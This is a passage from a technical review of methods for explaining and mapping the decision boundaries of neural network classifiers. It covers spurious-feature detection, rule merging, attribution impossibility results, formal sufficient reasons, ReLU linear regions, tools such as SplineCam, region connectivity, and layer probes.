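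Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but barely affected a neural network trained for the same task. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy revealed from the neural network's "aeroplane" heatmaps that this network partly relied on the padding that made each image square, because the padding of aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this reliance when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand.

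These edits are better evidence than the clusters, which only suggested what to edit. The number of clusters is also a poor measure of how many strategies the network uses. The source tag produced two clusters, probably because giving portrait and landscape heatmaps the same shape puts the tag in different places. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which scaled the method up, describes the number of clusters as a critical decision.

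Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a case where SpRAy works well. They coloured half the images of the digit 0 red and left all other digits white. The heatmaps for 0 split cleanly into a cluster that relied on colour and one that relied on shape. SpRAy struggled in their harder tests, where the misleading feature was more complex or almost always matched the class. A group of images that broke the pattern there could contain only 8 of the 800 training images. These small groups matter because they contain the inputs that a model relying on the misleading feature gets wrong. Delzer and Bender note that relevance scores from a deeper layer can separate features that overlap in the image, such as background texture and colour.

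Clustering the gradients of the two-line network would separate the two sides of the band, since gradients keep their signs. However, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) have the same gradient but belong to different classes, so a cluster of similar attributions can extend across the boundary.

### Merging local rules

A local rule gives ranges for several features and the class that the model assigns within those ranges. Because each rule has limits, a user can compare many rules to see which inputs they cover. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reports an early test on a random forest. The methods LORE and Anchor produced a rule for each training input, and the researchers merged the rules from the bottom up. Merging reduced about 600 LORE rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes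 GlocalX, which merges similar explanations in a hierarchy.

*Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) argues that methods usually generate each local explanation independently, so the explanations of two nearby inputs may be inconsistent. Merging these explanations into a tree doesn't remove the inconsistency.

A more recent method starts from attributions and builds the rules itself. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, take these steps for each class:

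1. Run a local explainer on many inputs and record which features it marks as important.
2. Find the sets of features that are often important together.
3. For each set, draw the smallest boxes around the inputs that the model assigns to the class, keeping inputs of other classes out.
4. Greedily select a few boxes that together cover the class's inputs.

Step 2 could produce an enormous number of sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. CFIRE keeps only closed sets, which are those that become less frequent when any feature is added. In a small example from Müller and colleagues, this reduces 19 frequent sets to 7 without losing information.

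CFIRE was tested on 14 tabular datasets, with 50 equally accurate models for each, because models with the same accuracy can rely on different features. It found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models and ran up to a hundred times faster than its strongest competitor. The choice of local explainer strongly affected the quality of the rules. An earlier method, CEGA, handles only two classes. The global version of Anchors requires the user to set the number of rules in advance, and can leave a class with no rule if that number is too low.

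CFIRE's boxes never extend beyond the observed inputs, so it leaves unobserved regions unexplained. The boxes also have sides parallel to the axes, so they fit slanted boundaries poorly. In the unit square, class 1 of the two-line network is a diagonal band with an area of 0.75. Two boxes with sides of 0.5, one in the upper left and one in the lower right, fit inside the band and cover two thirds of it. The rest consists of two triangles that touch the boundary. Adding smaller boxes covers more of these triangles, but no finite number of boxes reproduces the slanted lines exactly.

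### Two models with the same attribution

SP-LIME, SpRAy and CFIRE all start from attributions, so they can only be as informative as the attributions they collect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on attribution methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if its attributions for an input x add up to f(x) minus the output at the baseline, as those of integrated gradients do. When the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average output over it takes the place of the single output.
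- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

Integrated gradients is also linear, and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds when one feature changes by up to δ from its value in x. It assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside this interval, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption.

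An example with one feature shows the construction. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and take the models

A(z) = max(0, z − 1)

B(z) = 2·max(0, z) − 3·max(0, z − 1).

A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But near the input, A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of -1, so a user who takes the positive attribution to mean that raising the feature raises the score would be right about A but wrong about B.

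Conversely, two functions can be identical around the input but have different attributions. Let C equal A for z above 1 and 5(z − 1) below it. C matches A around the input but outputs −5 at the baseline, so its attribution is 6.

The proof generalises this example. Any behaviour near x can be extended to a model that depends on one feature only. By linearity, the attribution comes from that one-feature function, and by completeness it equals f(x) minus the baseline average. Changing the function far from x can move the baseline average to any value, so any local behaviour can occur with any attribution.

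Suppose a user must decide from the attribution whether the model is rising or falling. Given an attribution of 1, the user answers "falling" with some probability p, and so is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p. These add up to 1, so they can't both exceed 1/2, the probability of being right by tossing a coin. In the worst case over models, then, no decision rule based on the attribution beats random guessing, which is the theorem's conclusion.

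A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They checked these predictions by varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

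Bilodeau and colleagues propose skipping the attribution and querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and somewhere in a range of width δ it differs from zero by ε. Then it is also nonzero within ε/L on either side of that point. Unless the point is near the end of the range, a random query lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n queries all miss with probability (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. If the model ignores the feature, no query gives a false positive. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. For ten features, they give an example that needs about 20,000 queries to detect over 90% of the models that respond.

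The theorem does not cover every use of attributions. The gradient accurately describes the model in a small enough neighbourhood, and for a linear model all the tested methods recover the behaviour exactly. The theorem also doesn't rule out learning from attributions at several inputs. In the example above, the attributions at 1.9 and 2.1 are 0.9 and 1.1 for A, but 1.1 and 0.9 for B, so together they show which model is rising. But this works only because complete attributions add up to the model's output minus a constant, so the user could have learned the same thing by running the model twice. The experiment with edited horse pictures also relied on running the model, so its result doesn't depend on the accuracy of the heatmaps.

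### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Another line of research replaces feature weights with sets of features that meet a logical condition. Bassan, Amir and Katz define four such sets in their 2024 paper, *Local vs. Global Interpretability*:

- A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction for an input, whatever values the other features take.
- A local contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the prediction for an input while the other features stay fixed.
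- A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient for every input.
- A global contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the prediction for every input.

For example, a model might use three binary features, income, debt and age, and approve a loan exactly when income is high and debt is low, regardless of age.

| Applicant | Decision | Smallest sufficient reasons | Smallest contrastive reasons |
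|---|---|---|---|
| High income, low debt | Approve | {income, debt} | {income}, {debt} |
| Low income, low debt | Refuse | {income} | {income} |
| High income, high debt | Refuse | {debt} | {debt} |
| Low income, high debt | Refuse | {income}, {debt} | {income, debt} |

The smallest global sufficient reason is {income, debt}, because neither feature alone determines the decision for every applicant. The smallest global contrastive reason is the same set, because an applicant with low income and high debt must change both to get a different decision.

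Some local explanations can be combined exactly into a global one. Bassan and colleagues prove that a global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every local contrastive reason, and that the smallest set that does so is the smallest global sufficient reason. In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, and {2, 4} is a smallest set that shares a feature with each.

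A complete list of contrastive reasons across all inputs always includes single features. If changing several features together flips the prediction, changing them one at a time must also flip it at some step. The feature changed at that step is, on its own, a contrastive reason for the input reached just before it. The minimal global sufficient reason is therefore the set of all features that can flip the prediction on their own for at least one input. There is only one such set, whereas a single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons.

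### Which explanations are harder to compute

This difference in number affects how hard the explanations are to find. The table gives the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason, according to Bassan and colleagues.

| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

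No known algorithm solves NP-complete or coNP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still.

For a neural network, even checking whether one set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete. The local problem also requires a search through exponentially many candidate sets. The global problem avoids that search because an algorithm can start with all the features and try to remove each one once, and it reaches the same set whatever order it tries them in. With n features, this takes about n calls to a program that verifies properties of networks. The global problem is therefore easier than the local one, but each call can still be very slow.

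In a linear classifier, each feature's contribution to a prediction is its weight times its value. An algorithm can find a local reason by keeping the features that matter most until the others can no longer change the prediction. A global reason requires knowing whether each feature matters for at least one input. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if the other features can bring the score very close to the boundary. Checking this amounts to solving the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target.

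Whether the local or the global version of a question is harder to compute depends on the question as well as the model. For example, a feature is necessary for a prediction if it belongs to every sufficient reason. In a neural network, checking whether a feature is necessary takes polynomial time for one input but is coNP-complete for all inputs.

### Monotonicity, submodularity and greedy search

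A global sufficient reason must hold without exception, so it often includes nearly every feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, a 2026 paper, instead measures how close a set of features comes to being sufficient. For one input x, the local value of a set S is the probability that a random input with the same values on S gets the same prediction as x. The global value is the average of this probability over all inputs. The global contrastive value is the average probability that the prediction changes when the features in S are redrawn at random and the others stay fixed.

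The next table gives these values for the loan model when all combinations of features are equally likely. The local column is for an applicant with low income and low debt, whom the model rejects.

| Set | Local sufficiency | Global sufficiency | Global contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Income and debt | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |

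A value is monotone if adding a feature never lowers it. The local value is not monotone. For example, a refusal has a probability of 0.75 without any information, but learning that the applicant's debt is low reduces this to 0.5. The global value is monotone because adding a feature splits the inputs into finer groups, and although agreement may fall in some groups, its average over all of them cannot fall.

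Suppose a greedy algorithm removes features one at a time until removing any other feature would take the value below a required threshold. If the value is monotone, removing several more features at once would also take it below the threshold, so no smaller subset of the remaining features can work, whereas one might if the value were not monotone. *Unifying Formal Explanations* uses this to prove that such a minimal global set can be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. The local version remains NP-hard for neural networks.

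A value is submodular if a feature adds less when more features are already in the set. The global contrastive value is submodular when features are independent. In the loan model, for example, debt adds 0.25 to the empty set but only 0.125 once income is present. Submodularity makes greedy addition reliable. Suppose k features together would raise the value by R. Because gains shrink as the set grows, their separate gains add up to at least R, so at least one of them adds R/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original shortfall remains, which is less than 1/e. SP-LIME's coverage is also monotone and submodular, and its 63% guarantee comes from this argument.

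*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that a greedy algorithm finds a global contrastive reason larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the dataset's size. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for local reasons unless P = NP. Global sufficiency is harder to approximate than global contrast because the gain from adding a feature grows as the set grows. In the loan model, debt adds 0.125 on its own and 0.25 when income is already in the set. A greedy algorithm can therefore overlook features that are useful only in combination.

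*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) shows that greedy addition can fail badly on parity problems, where the class depends on whether an odd or even number of certain features are on. Knowing all but one of these features reveals nothing about the class, so greedy addition has nothing to guide its choice of features. It found the best set in 7 of 120 runs with at least two such features.

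They also object to taking probabilities from a dataset, which covers a negligible share of all possible inputs. In the extreme case, a column with a different value in every row, such as an exact income, counts as perfectly sufficient because each row is compared only with itself.

Their alternative, the spectral explainer, queries the model on new inputs and writes the model as a sum of terms, each involving a particular set of features. If the classes are −1 and +1, the global value of a set K is (1 + W)/2, where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that involve only features in K. The loan model has four terms, for the constant, income, debt and their combination, each with a squared coefficient of 1/4. The empty set therefore scores (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625, as in the table. Because combinations have their own terms, the method can detect features that are useless alone.

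The spectral explainer found the best set in all 130 of its parity runs. On small neural networks trained on nine real datasets, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, while greedy addition found it in 211. Even when greedy addition missed, it came within 0.018 of the best value, so these datasets seem to contain few combinations as misleading as parity. Greedy addition also finished in a fraction of a second, while the spectral explainer took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five features.

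### Why a sufficient set is not a map of the boundary

A global sufficient set identifies the features that determine the class, but not how they determine it. In the loan example, replacing "and" with "or" would approve applicants who have a high income or low debt, but the smallest global sufficient set would still be {income, debt}. Ten different classifiers of two yes-or-no features have both features as their smallest global sufficient set.

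With continuous features, infinitely many boundaries share the same set of features. For the two-line network the set is {x₁, x₂}, and it would be the same if the boundary were a circle or a single slanted line.

The sets that Koriche and Bounia report can look more like a map, because each feature comes with a threshold. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the best set of three is being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being under 25. Two random inputs that agree on these three tests receive the same prediction about 86% of the time. However, Koriche and Bounia split each numerical feature at its median before training the network, so the threshold of 31 is the median age in the data rather than one learned by the network. Their method also treats features as independent, so some of the inputs used to calculate the 86% describe people who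 are both over 31 and under 25.

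## How can the whole boundary be described in the space of inputs?

A description of the whole boundary must give its position everywhere and how its parts fit together. For a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z), an exact description exists in principle as a finite list of flat pieces, each within one linear region. This list is far too long to write out for a network of practical size, so researchers compute the boundary exactly on a small part of the input space or settle for partial information elsewhere.

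### How a ReLU network folds a flat boundary

Each unit in the first layer switches between on and off at a hyperplane in the input space. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two inputs and three units. The three lines divide the plane into seven regions, one fewer than the eight possible on–off patterns, because at least one unit is on at every point. n hyperplanes in d dimensions create at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes.

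Adding layers can increase the number of regions much faster than adding units to a single layer. Huchette and colleagues describe a layer of four units that turns a single input into a zigzag with four straight segments. Each further layer repeats the zigzag inside every segment, so L layers produce 4ᴸ regions. Ten such layers, with 40 units in total, produce over a million regions, whereas a single layer of 40 units could divide one input into at most 41.

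Huchette and colleagues define a linear region by its on–off pattern. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) defines it as the largest connected set on which the network computes one linear function plus a constant. Under the second definition, one region can include several on–off patterns. For example, if the next layer gives a unit a weight of zero, switching that unit on changes the pattern but not the output.

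The units of the second layer also switch at flat hyperplanes, but these lie in the space of first-layer outputs. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024) explain in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* that such a hyperplane, when traced back to the input space, folds wherever it crosses a first-layer hyperplane. Hyperplanes from each later layer fold at those of all earlier layers. The decision boundary between two classes is the last hyperplane in this sequence, so it can have the most folds.

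The calculation is short for any one region P. Inside P, the last hidden representation is h = A_P x + c_P, for some matrix A_P and vector c_P. Substituting this into the linear head's boundary, w·h + b = 0, gives

w·(A_P x + c_P) + b = 0.

The whole boundary is the union, over all regions, of the part of each such hyperplane that lies inside its own region.

The boundary of the earlier score x₁ + 3·max(0, x₂) − 2 has one fold, at (2, 0), where the normal turns from (1, 0) to (1, 3). The change in the normal, (0, 3), is perpendicular to the line x₂ = 0 where the unit switches. The same holds at every fold where one unit switches, because otherwise the score would jump there. Tracing a hyperplane from a hidden layer back to the input space can also split it. In the two-line network, one line in the hidden layer becomes two parallel lines in the input space.

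Within a single region, even the nearest boundary point is easy to find, because each piece of the boundary is flat. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) attributes all the difficulty to the number of relevant regions and how their pieces join.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) reduces the work by visiting only regions that the boundary crosses. The algorithm starts in one such region, finds the faces the boundary passes through, and steps across them into the neighbouring regions. It is certain to find every piece only if the boundary is connected. In the two-line network, it would follow whichever line it started on and miss the other.

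### SplineCam

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, avoid this problem by computing every linear region on a two-dimensional slice. The user chooses a flat polygon in the input space, often in the plane through three images. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Find the line where each first-layer hyperplane cuts the plane, and compute where these lines cross one another and the polygon's sides.
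2. Sort the crossings along each line and join neighbours, which produces a graph of nodes and edges.
3. Starting from an edge, search for the shortest route through the graph from one of its ends to the other. The edge and the route enclose one region. Repeat until the search has used every interior edge twice, once for the region on each side.
4. Compute the linear formula for each region, use it to trace the next layer's hyperplanes back to the slice, and divide the region again in the same way.
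5. After the last hidden layer, trace back the output hyperplane. The parts that fall inside their own regions form the boundary on the slice.

The result is exact up to rounding error and requires no sampling. The number of regions grows at most in proportion to n², where n is the number of lines. For an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 units, SplineCam found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. Three slices through the input space of a convolutional network that distinguishes tabby cats from Egyptian cats each contained about 60,000 to 120,000 regions and took 5 to 14 minutes.

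Humayun and colleagues also applied SplineCam to VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For simplicity, they replaced layers that take the maximum of neighbouring values with layers that average them or skip positions. The computation is therefore exact for the modified network.

The slices can show how training moves the boundary. Balestriero and colleagues describe a four-layer network trained to classify handwritten digits. When its training error first came close to zero, regions were dense around the training images. After about 37 times as much training, the slice had half as many regions, and nearly all of them lay along the decision boundary. The network's output had become flatter around the images and changed more sharply between classes.

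SplineCam can also generate any number of inputs exactly on the boundary. On a slice through clothing images, points on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both. On a slice through digits, some points on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s to a human eye, which suggests that the boundary is misplaced there. Every point on a slice is a weighted combination of the three images that define it, so these examples can't include any other kind of boundary input.

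A slice also distorts distances. Suppose the boundary is a hyperplane at distance d from an image, and the slice passes through the image at a random orientation. The distance to the boundary within the slice is d divided by the length of the unit normal's projection onto the slice. In D dimensions, the average squared length of that projection is 2/D. The cat images have 64 × 64 pixels, which Balestriero and colleagues count as 4,096 inputs, so the boundary would typically look about 45 times further away than it is. The boundary may also be missing from the slice entirely. In one slice through a cat classifier, it moved out of view between the 100th and 150th passes through the training data, although the network still separated the two classes.

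Two pieces of boundary that look separate on a slice may also join outside it. Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise the regions near an image, because the average region size varied little over 20 random orientations of the slice. For five images, the standard deviation of that average was 13 to 30 times smaller than the largest standard deviation of region sizes within one slice. But an average over many regions normally varies much less than the sizes of individual regions, and a stable average size doesn't show where the boundary lies.

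### Connected regions and curved boundaries

Class 0 in the two-line network consists of two separate half-planes, so a ReLU network can have a disconnected decision region. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, tested whether trained image classifiers have such regions by searching for paths between inputs of the same predicted class that stay within that class. Their algorithm takes the midpoint of two inputs and, if the network assigns it to another class, moves it by the smallest change that restores the original class. If either half of the path still leaves the class, the algorithm repeats this on each half.

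The path-finding algorithm was tested on CaffeNet, an early classifier of ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. The first setting paired two ordinary photographs from the same class. In the other two, one image was either a photograph of something else or random noise, changed slightly so that the network put it in the class. The algorithm found a path for every pair, so even inputs that look nothing like the class appear to belong to the same connected region. However, the experiment covered only a sample of pairs, and the algorithm checked each path only at sampled points.

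These regions are connected but not convex. A convex region contains every mixture of its members. About 80% of random mixtures of two photographs from the same region stayed in it, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

In 2019, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary applied a stricter test by following whole straight lines between images, on their easier task of separating ships from planes. Of the lines between pairs of correctly classified test ships, 89% stayed in the ship class throughout. Every ship had such a line to at least 220 others, and chains of these lines connected every pair. They conclude that the region is star-shaped, meaning that it contains a point from which a straight line reaches every other point without leaving the region, but these figures do not establish that such a point exists. If the boundary were flat, the class scores would stay tied along a line between any two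 boundary points. They did not, which is further evidence that the boundary bends.

Fawzi and colleagues also measured how the boundary curves near natural images. They took the boundary point closest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, for two small networks called LeNet and NiN. If F is the difference between the two class scores and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the curvature in a direction v along the boundary is

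vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖).

Curvature was close to zero in most directions and substantial in only a few. A ReLU network's boundary is exactly flat inside each linear region, so any nonzero curvature reported for such a network must describe how the boundary folds over some distance.

The strongly curved directions were largely the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues used training images to estimate 200 shared directions for each network. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has about 25% of its length in the space spanned by 200 such directions. The smallest changes that altered a prediction had 64% for LeNet and 60% for NiN, while the differences between two images had about 10%. A straight line between two images therefore runs mostly in directions where the boundary is nearly flat. This may explain why a line between two images of the same class usually doesn't cross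 the boundary, even though a tiny change to an image can.

### Filling loops inside a region

A connected region can have a hole through it, as a ring does. A loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop in it is the edge of a disc-shaped surface that lies inside the region.

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (May 2026), Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether loops can be filled in this way. They joined four images with the same predicted class into a loop, using Fawzi and colleagues' paths. Their algorithm then stretched a surface across the loop and divided it into four-sided patches.

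A large patch passed if the network gave the right class at every point of a grid laid over it. A very small patch passed if its four corners had the right class and differed by at most half a grey level out of 256, measured as a root mean square. The algorithm split each failing patch into four and moved any new interior corner with the wrong class back into the region, while keeping the loop itself fixed. If a patch still failed after 14 levels of splitting, the loop counted as unresolved.

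The main experiment used six pretrained ImageNet classifiers and one loop for each of the 1,000 classes.

| Model | Loops filled | Filled without splitting | Average number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,198 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
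| Swin-T | 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

No loop needed more than ten levels of splitting. The differences between models are hard to interpret because each model had its own loops. In about a fifth of the classes tested, visiting the same four images in a different order changed whether the surface needed splitting.

Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The algorithm filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in two untrained ones. An untrained network assigns nearly every image to one class, so they first subtracted each class's average score. This subtraction changes the regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

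To check that the method could report failure, they tested it on an artificial ring-shaped region with a known hole. The algorithm left the loop around the hole unresolved when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but missed the hole and accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. Small departures from the class also occurred in real models. When they checked two of the Swin-T surfaces at 8,450 points, six points had the wrong class, all inside patches that had passed because of their size.

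The 6,000 successes are good evidence that large holes are uncommon around loops of this kind. But four images per class cover little of a region, and a loop can only reveal a hole that it goes around. The test also can't detect an enclosed, ball-shaped pocket of another class, because in three or more dimensions a surface that fills the loop can pass around the pocket.

### Proving that a whole region has one class

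Sampling can miss exceptions between the sampled points. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses logic to rule them out. A space explanation of a class is a formula about the input features, and the network assigns that class to every input that satisfies the formula. The formula can relate features to one another, so the region it describes can have slanted sides, unlike the boxes produced by rules that give each feature a separate range.

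The method starts from one input and its predicted class. Formula A specifies the input's exact feature values. Formula B encodes the network and the condition that its output is some other class. An automated solver proves that A and B cannot both be true. From that proof, Craig interpolation extracts a third formula, I. A implies I, I contradicts B, and I uses only the variables that A and B share, which are the input features. The network therefore assigns the original class to every input that satisfies I.

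For the input (0.4, 0.4) in the two-line network, one valid result is 0.7 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.9. The exact point (0.4, 0.4) and the entire class-1 band are also valid, so how useful the explanation is depends on the interpolation algorithm. In the experiments, the most cautious algorithm left every feature at its original value, so its explanation covered only the starting input. The next table gives results for a less cautious algorithm.

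| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Average inequalities per explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack risk | 13 | 50 in one layer | 51 | 0.04 s |
| Obesity level | 15 | 10, 20 and 10 in three layers | 46 | 0.34 s |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 200 in one layer | 209 | 10.25 s |

Further tests used digit images of up to 50 × 50 pixels and networks with up to four hidden layers of 50 units. Running time grew little with the number of inputs but considerably with depth. Labbaf and colleagues leave convolutional networks to future work, so they have not yet applied the method to image classifiers like those in the loop experiment.

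A formula with 51 inequalities is also hard to read. With one algorithm, exhaustive simplification reduced the heart-attack explanations from 51 inequalities to about four, taking 17 seconds per explanation. On the other two datasets, this simplification exceeded a two-hour limit for 50 inputs.

Labbaf and colleagues often plot a 13-dimensional region by projecting it onto two features. The projection marks a pair of values if any setting of the other 11 features puts it in the region, so one explanation covered the whole plot without covering the whole input space. A slice that fixes the other features can be compared directly with the boundary, but it holds only for those fixed values.

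The guarantee covers only inputs inside the region. Inputs outside it may belong to the same class or a different one, so the region's edge need not lie on the decision boundary. Users can merge explanations of several inputs to prove the class of a larger area, but the merged formula still describes the boundary only where that area reaches the boundary.

### Studying the boundary through low-margin inputs

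For larger networks, *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes studying the boundary through data. The goal is to describe how a model behaves on all inputs within a distance τ of the boundary. Computing this set is infeasible because the boundary is known only implicitly and the set is infinite. The paper instead uses the inputs in a dataset that have the smallest margins (the lowest 20% in its experiments).

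The experiments tested whether a network can be split into a smaller component for each class without changing its decisions near the boundary. The test is demanding because it uses low-margin inputs, where small changes to the scores are most likely to alter the answer. For BERT-small, a language model trained to sort texts into 14 topics, the split version disagreed with the original on 5.2% of these inputs, within the permitted 10%. On a news dataset with four topics, disagreement reached 21%. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, also exceeded the limit when their components had to be distinct.

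The substitution has two problems. First, a small margin is not the same as a small distance. In the two-line network, every input with a negative sum has a margin of 0.5, however far it is from the boundary. The paper adds a correction for sampling error, which raises the 5.2% to 6.4%, but it doesn't account for this mismatch.

The second is that the method can examine only the parts of the boundary that the data come near. The paper states that its low-margin set is not a sound over-approximation, meaning that it isn't guaranteed to include everything near the boundary. The total disagreement between the two models is bounded by ε + δ, where ε is their disagreement rate near the boundary and δ is the probability that a randomly drawn input is away from the boundary and the models disagree on it. Low-margin inputs can be used to estimate ε but not δ. Both quantities are also defined over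 the distribution the data come from, so they don't cover inputs that this distribution never produces.

Suppose the two-line network's dataset contains only inputs whose sums are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The fifth of these inputs with the smallest margins have sums between 0.3 and 0.7, around the first boundary line. A different network that put every input with a sum above 0.5 in class 1 would agree with the original on the entire dataset but lack the second boundary line.

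## How does the boundary form from one layer to the next?

Every hidden layer has its own decision boundary, made up of the representations for which the remaining layers give the two top classes equal scores. It can be simpler than the boundary in input space, as in the two-line network. Computing it exactly at every layer of a large network is impractical, so researchers run a dataset through the network and measure how well each layer separates the classes. Linear probes test whether flat boundaries can separate the classes, nearest-neighbour agreement tests whether nearby representations share a class, and density peaks show whether the representations form distinct clumps.

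### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on one layer's representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, define the probe at layer k as

softmax(W hₖ + b),

where hₖ is the layer representation. W and b are the probe's own parameters, and training chooses them to predict the correct labels. The network's parameters stay fixed, so the probe measures the layer without changing it. The probe's flat boundary is also separate from the network's own boundary at that layer, which can be folded.

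Alain and Bengio attached probes to ResNet-50, a classifier of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The probes' error on validation images fell at almost every block, from 94% after the first of 16 blocks to 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over the whole image, which left 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last. The extra numbers may account for some of the improvement, although the error did not fall at the eighth block, one of the blocks where their number doubled.

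A layer cannot add information about the class, because it computes its output from the previous layer alone. But a linear classifier can use the information more easily in deeper layers. Training pushes only the last layer directly towards linear separability, and Alain and Bengio describe separability in the earlier layers as a by-product.

Some of this separability exists before training. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose parameters were still random. A probe's accuracy at a trained layer is therefore most informative when compared with its accuracy at the same layer before training.

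Probe accuracy does not always keep rising through to the end of the network. *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026) divided two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a VGG-19 and a vision transformer, into five parts each and applied kernel probes, which can follow curved boundaries. Accuracy was usually highest one or two parts before the last.

### Neighbours and density peaks

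Nearest-neighbour agreement needs no training. For each of N inputs, it counts how many of the k nearest representations at a layer belong to the same class. If that number is nᵢ for input i, the agreement is

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ nᵢ/k.

Density peaks use the same distances to find clumps without class labels. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, estimate the density around each representation as

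ρᵢ = k / (N ω rᵢᵈ),

where rᵢ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. The exponent d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and ω is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. A layer can have 100,000 activations, but its intrinsic dimension is typically between 10 and 100.

A representation is a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and is not itself among the k nearest neighbours of a denser point. Every other point joins the same peak as its nearest denser neighbour. The densest point on the border between two peaks is their saddle. Because random variation also produces small peaks, the method merges a peak with its neighbour if

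log ρ(peak) − log ρ(saddle) < 2Z √((4k + 2) / (k(k + 1))),

where Z sets the required statistical confidence.

The two-line network shows how the three measures can disagree. Suppose x₁ = x₂ for every input and the sums are spread evenly from 0 to 2. A probe on the inputs can match only one of the two boundary lines, so its accuracy is at most 75%, while a probe on the hidden layer can reach 100%. Nearest-neighbour agreement is already close to 1 among the inputs, because almost every input is surrounded by others of its class. Density peaks don't identify either class in either layer, because the inputs have the same density everywhere and the hidden layer's density changes only at (1, 0), in the middle of class 1.

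A linear probe can miss classes that are well separated by a curved or broken boundary, while density peaks miss classes that have no sparse region between them. Nearest-neighbour agreement depends on the scale of each direction, so large variation unrelated to class dominates the distances and can hide a small but consistent difference between classes. A probe can still detect that difference by giving it a large weight.

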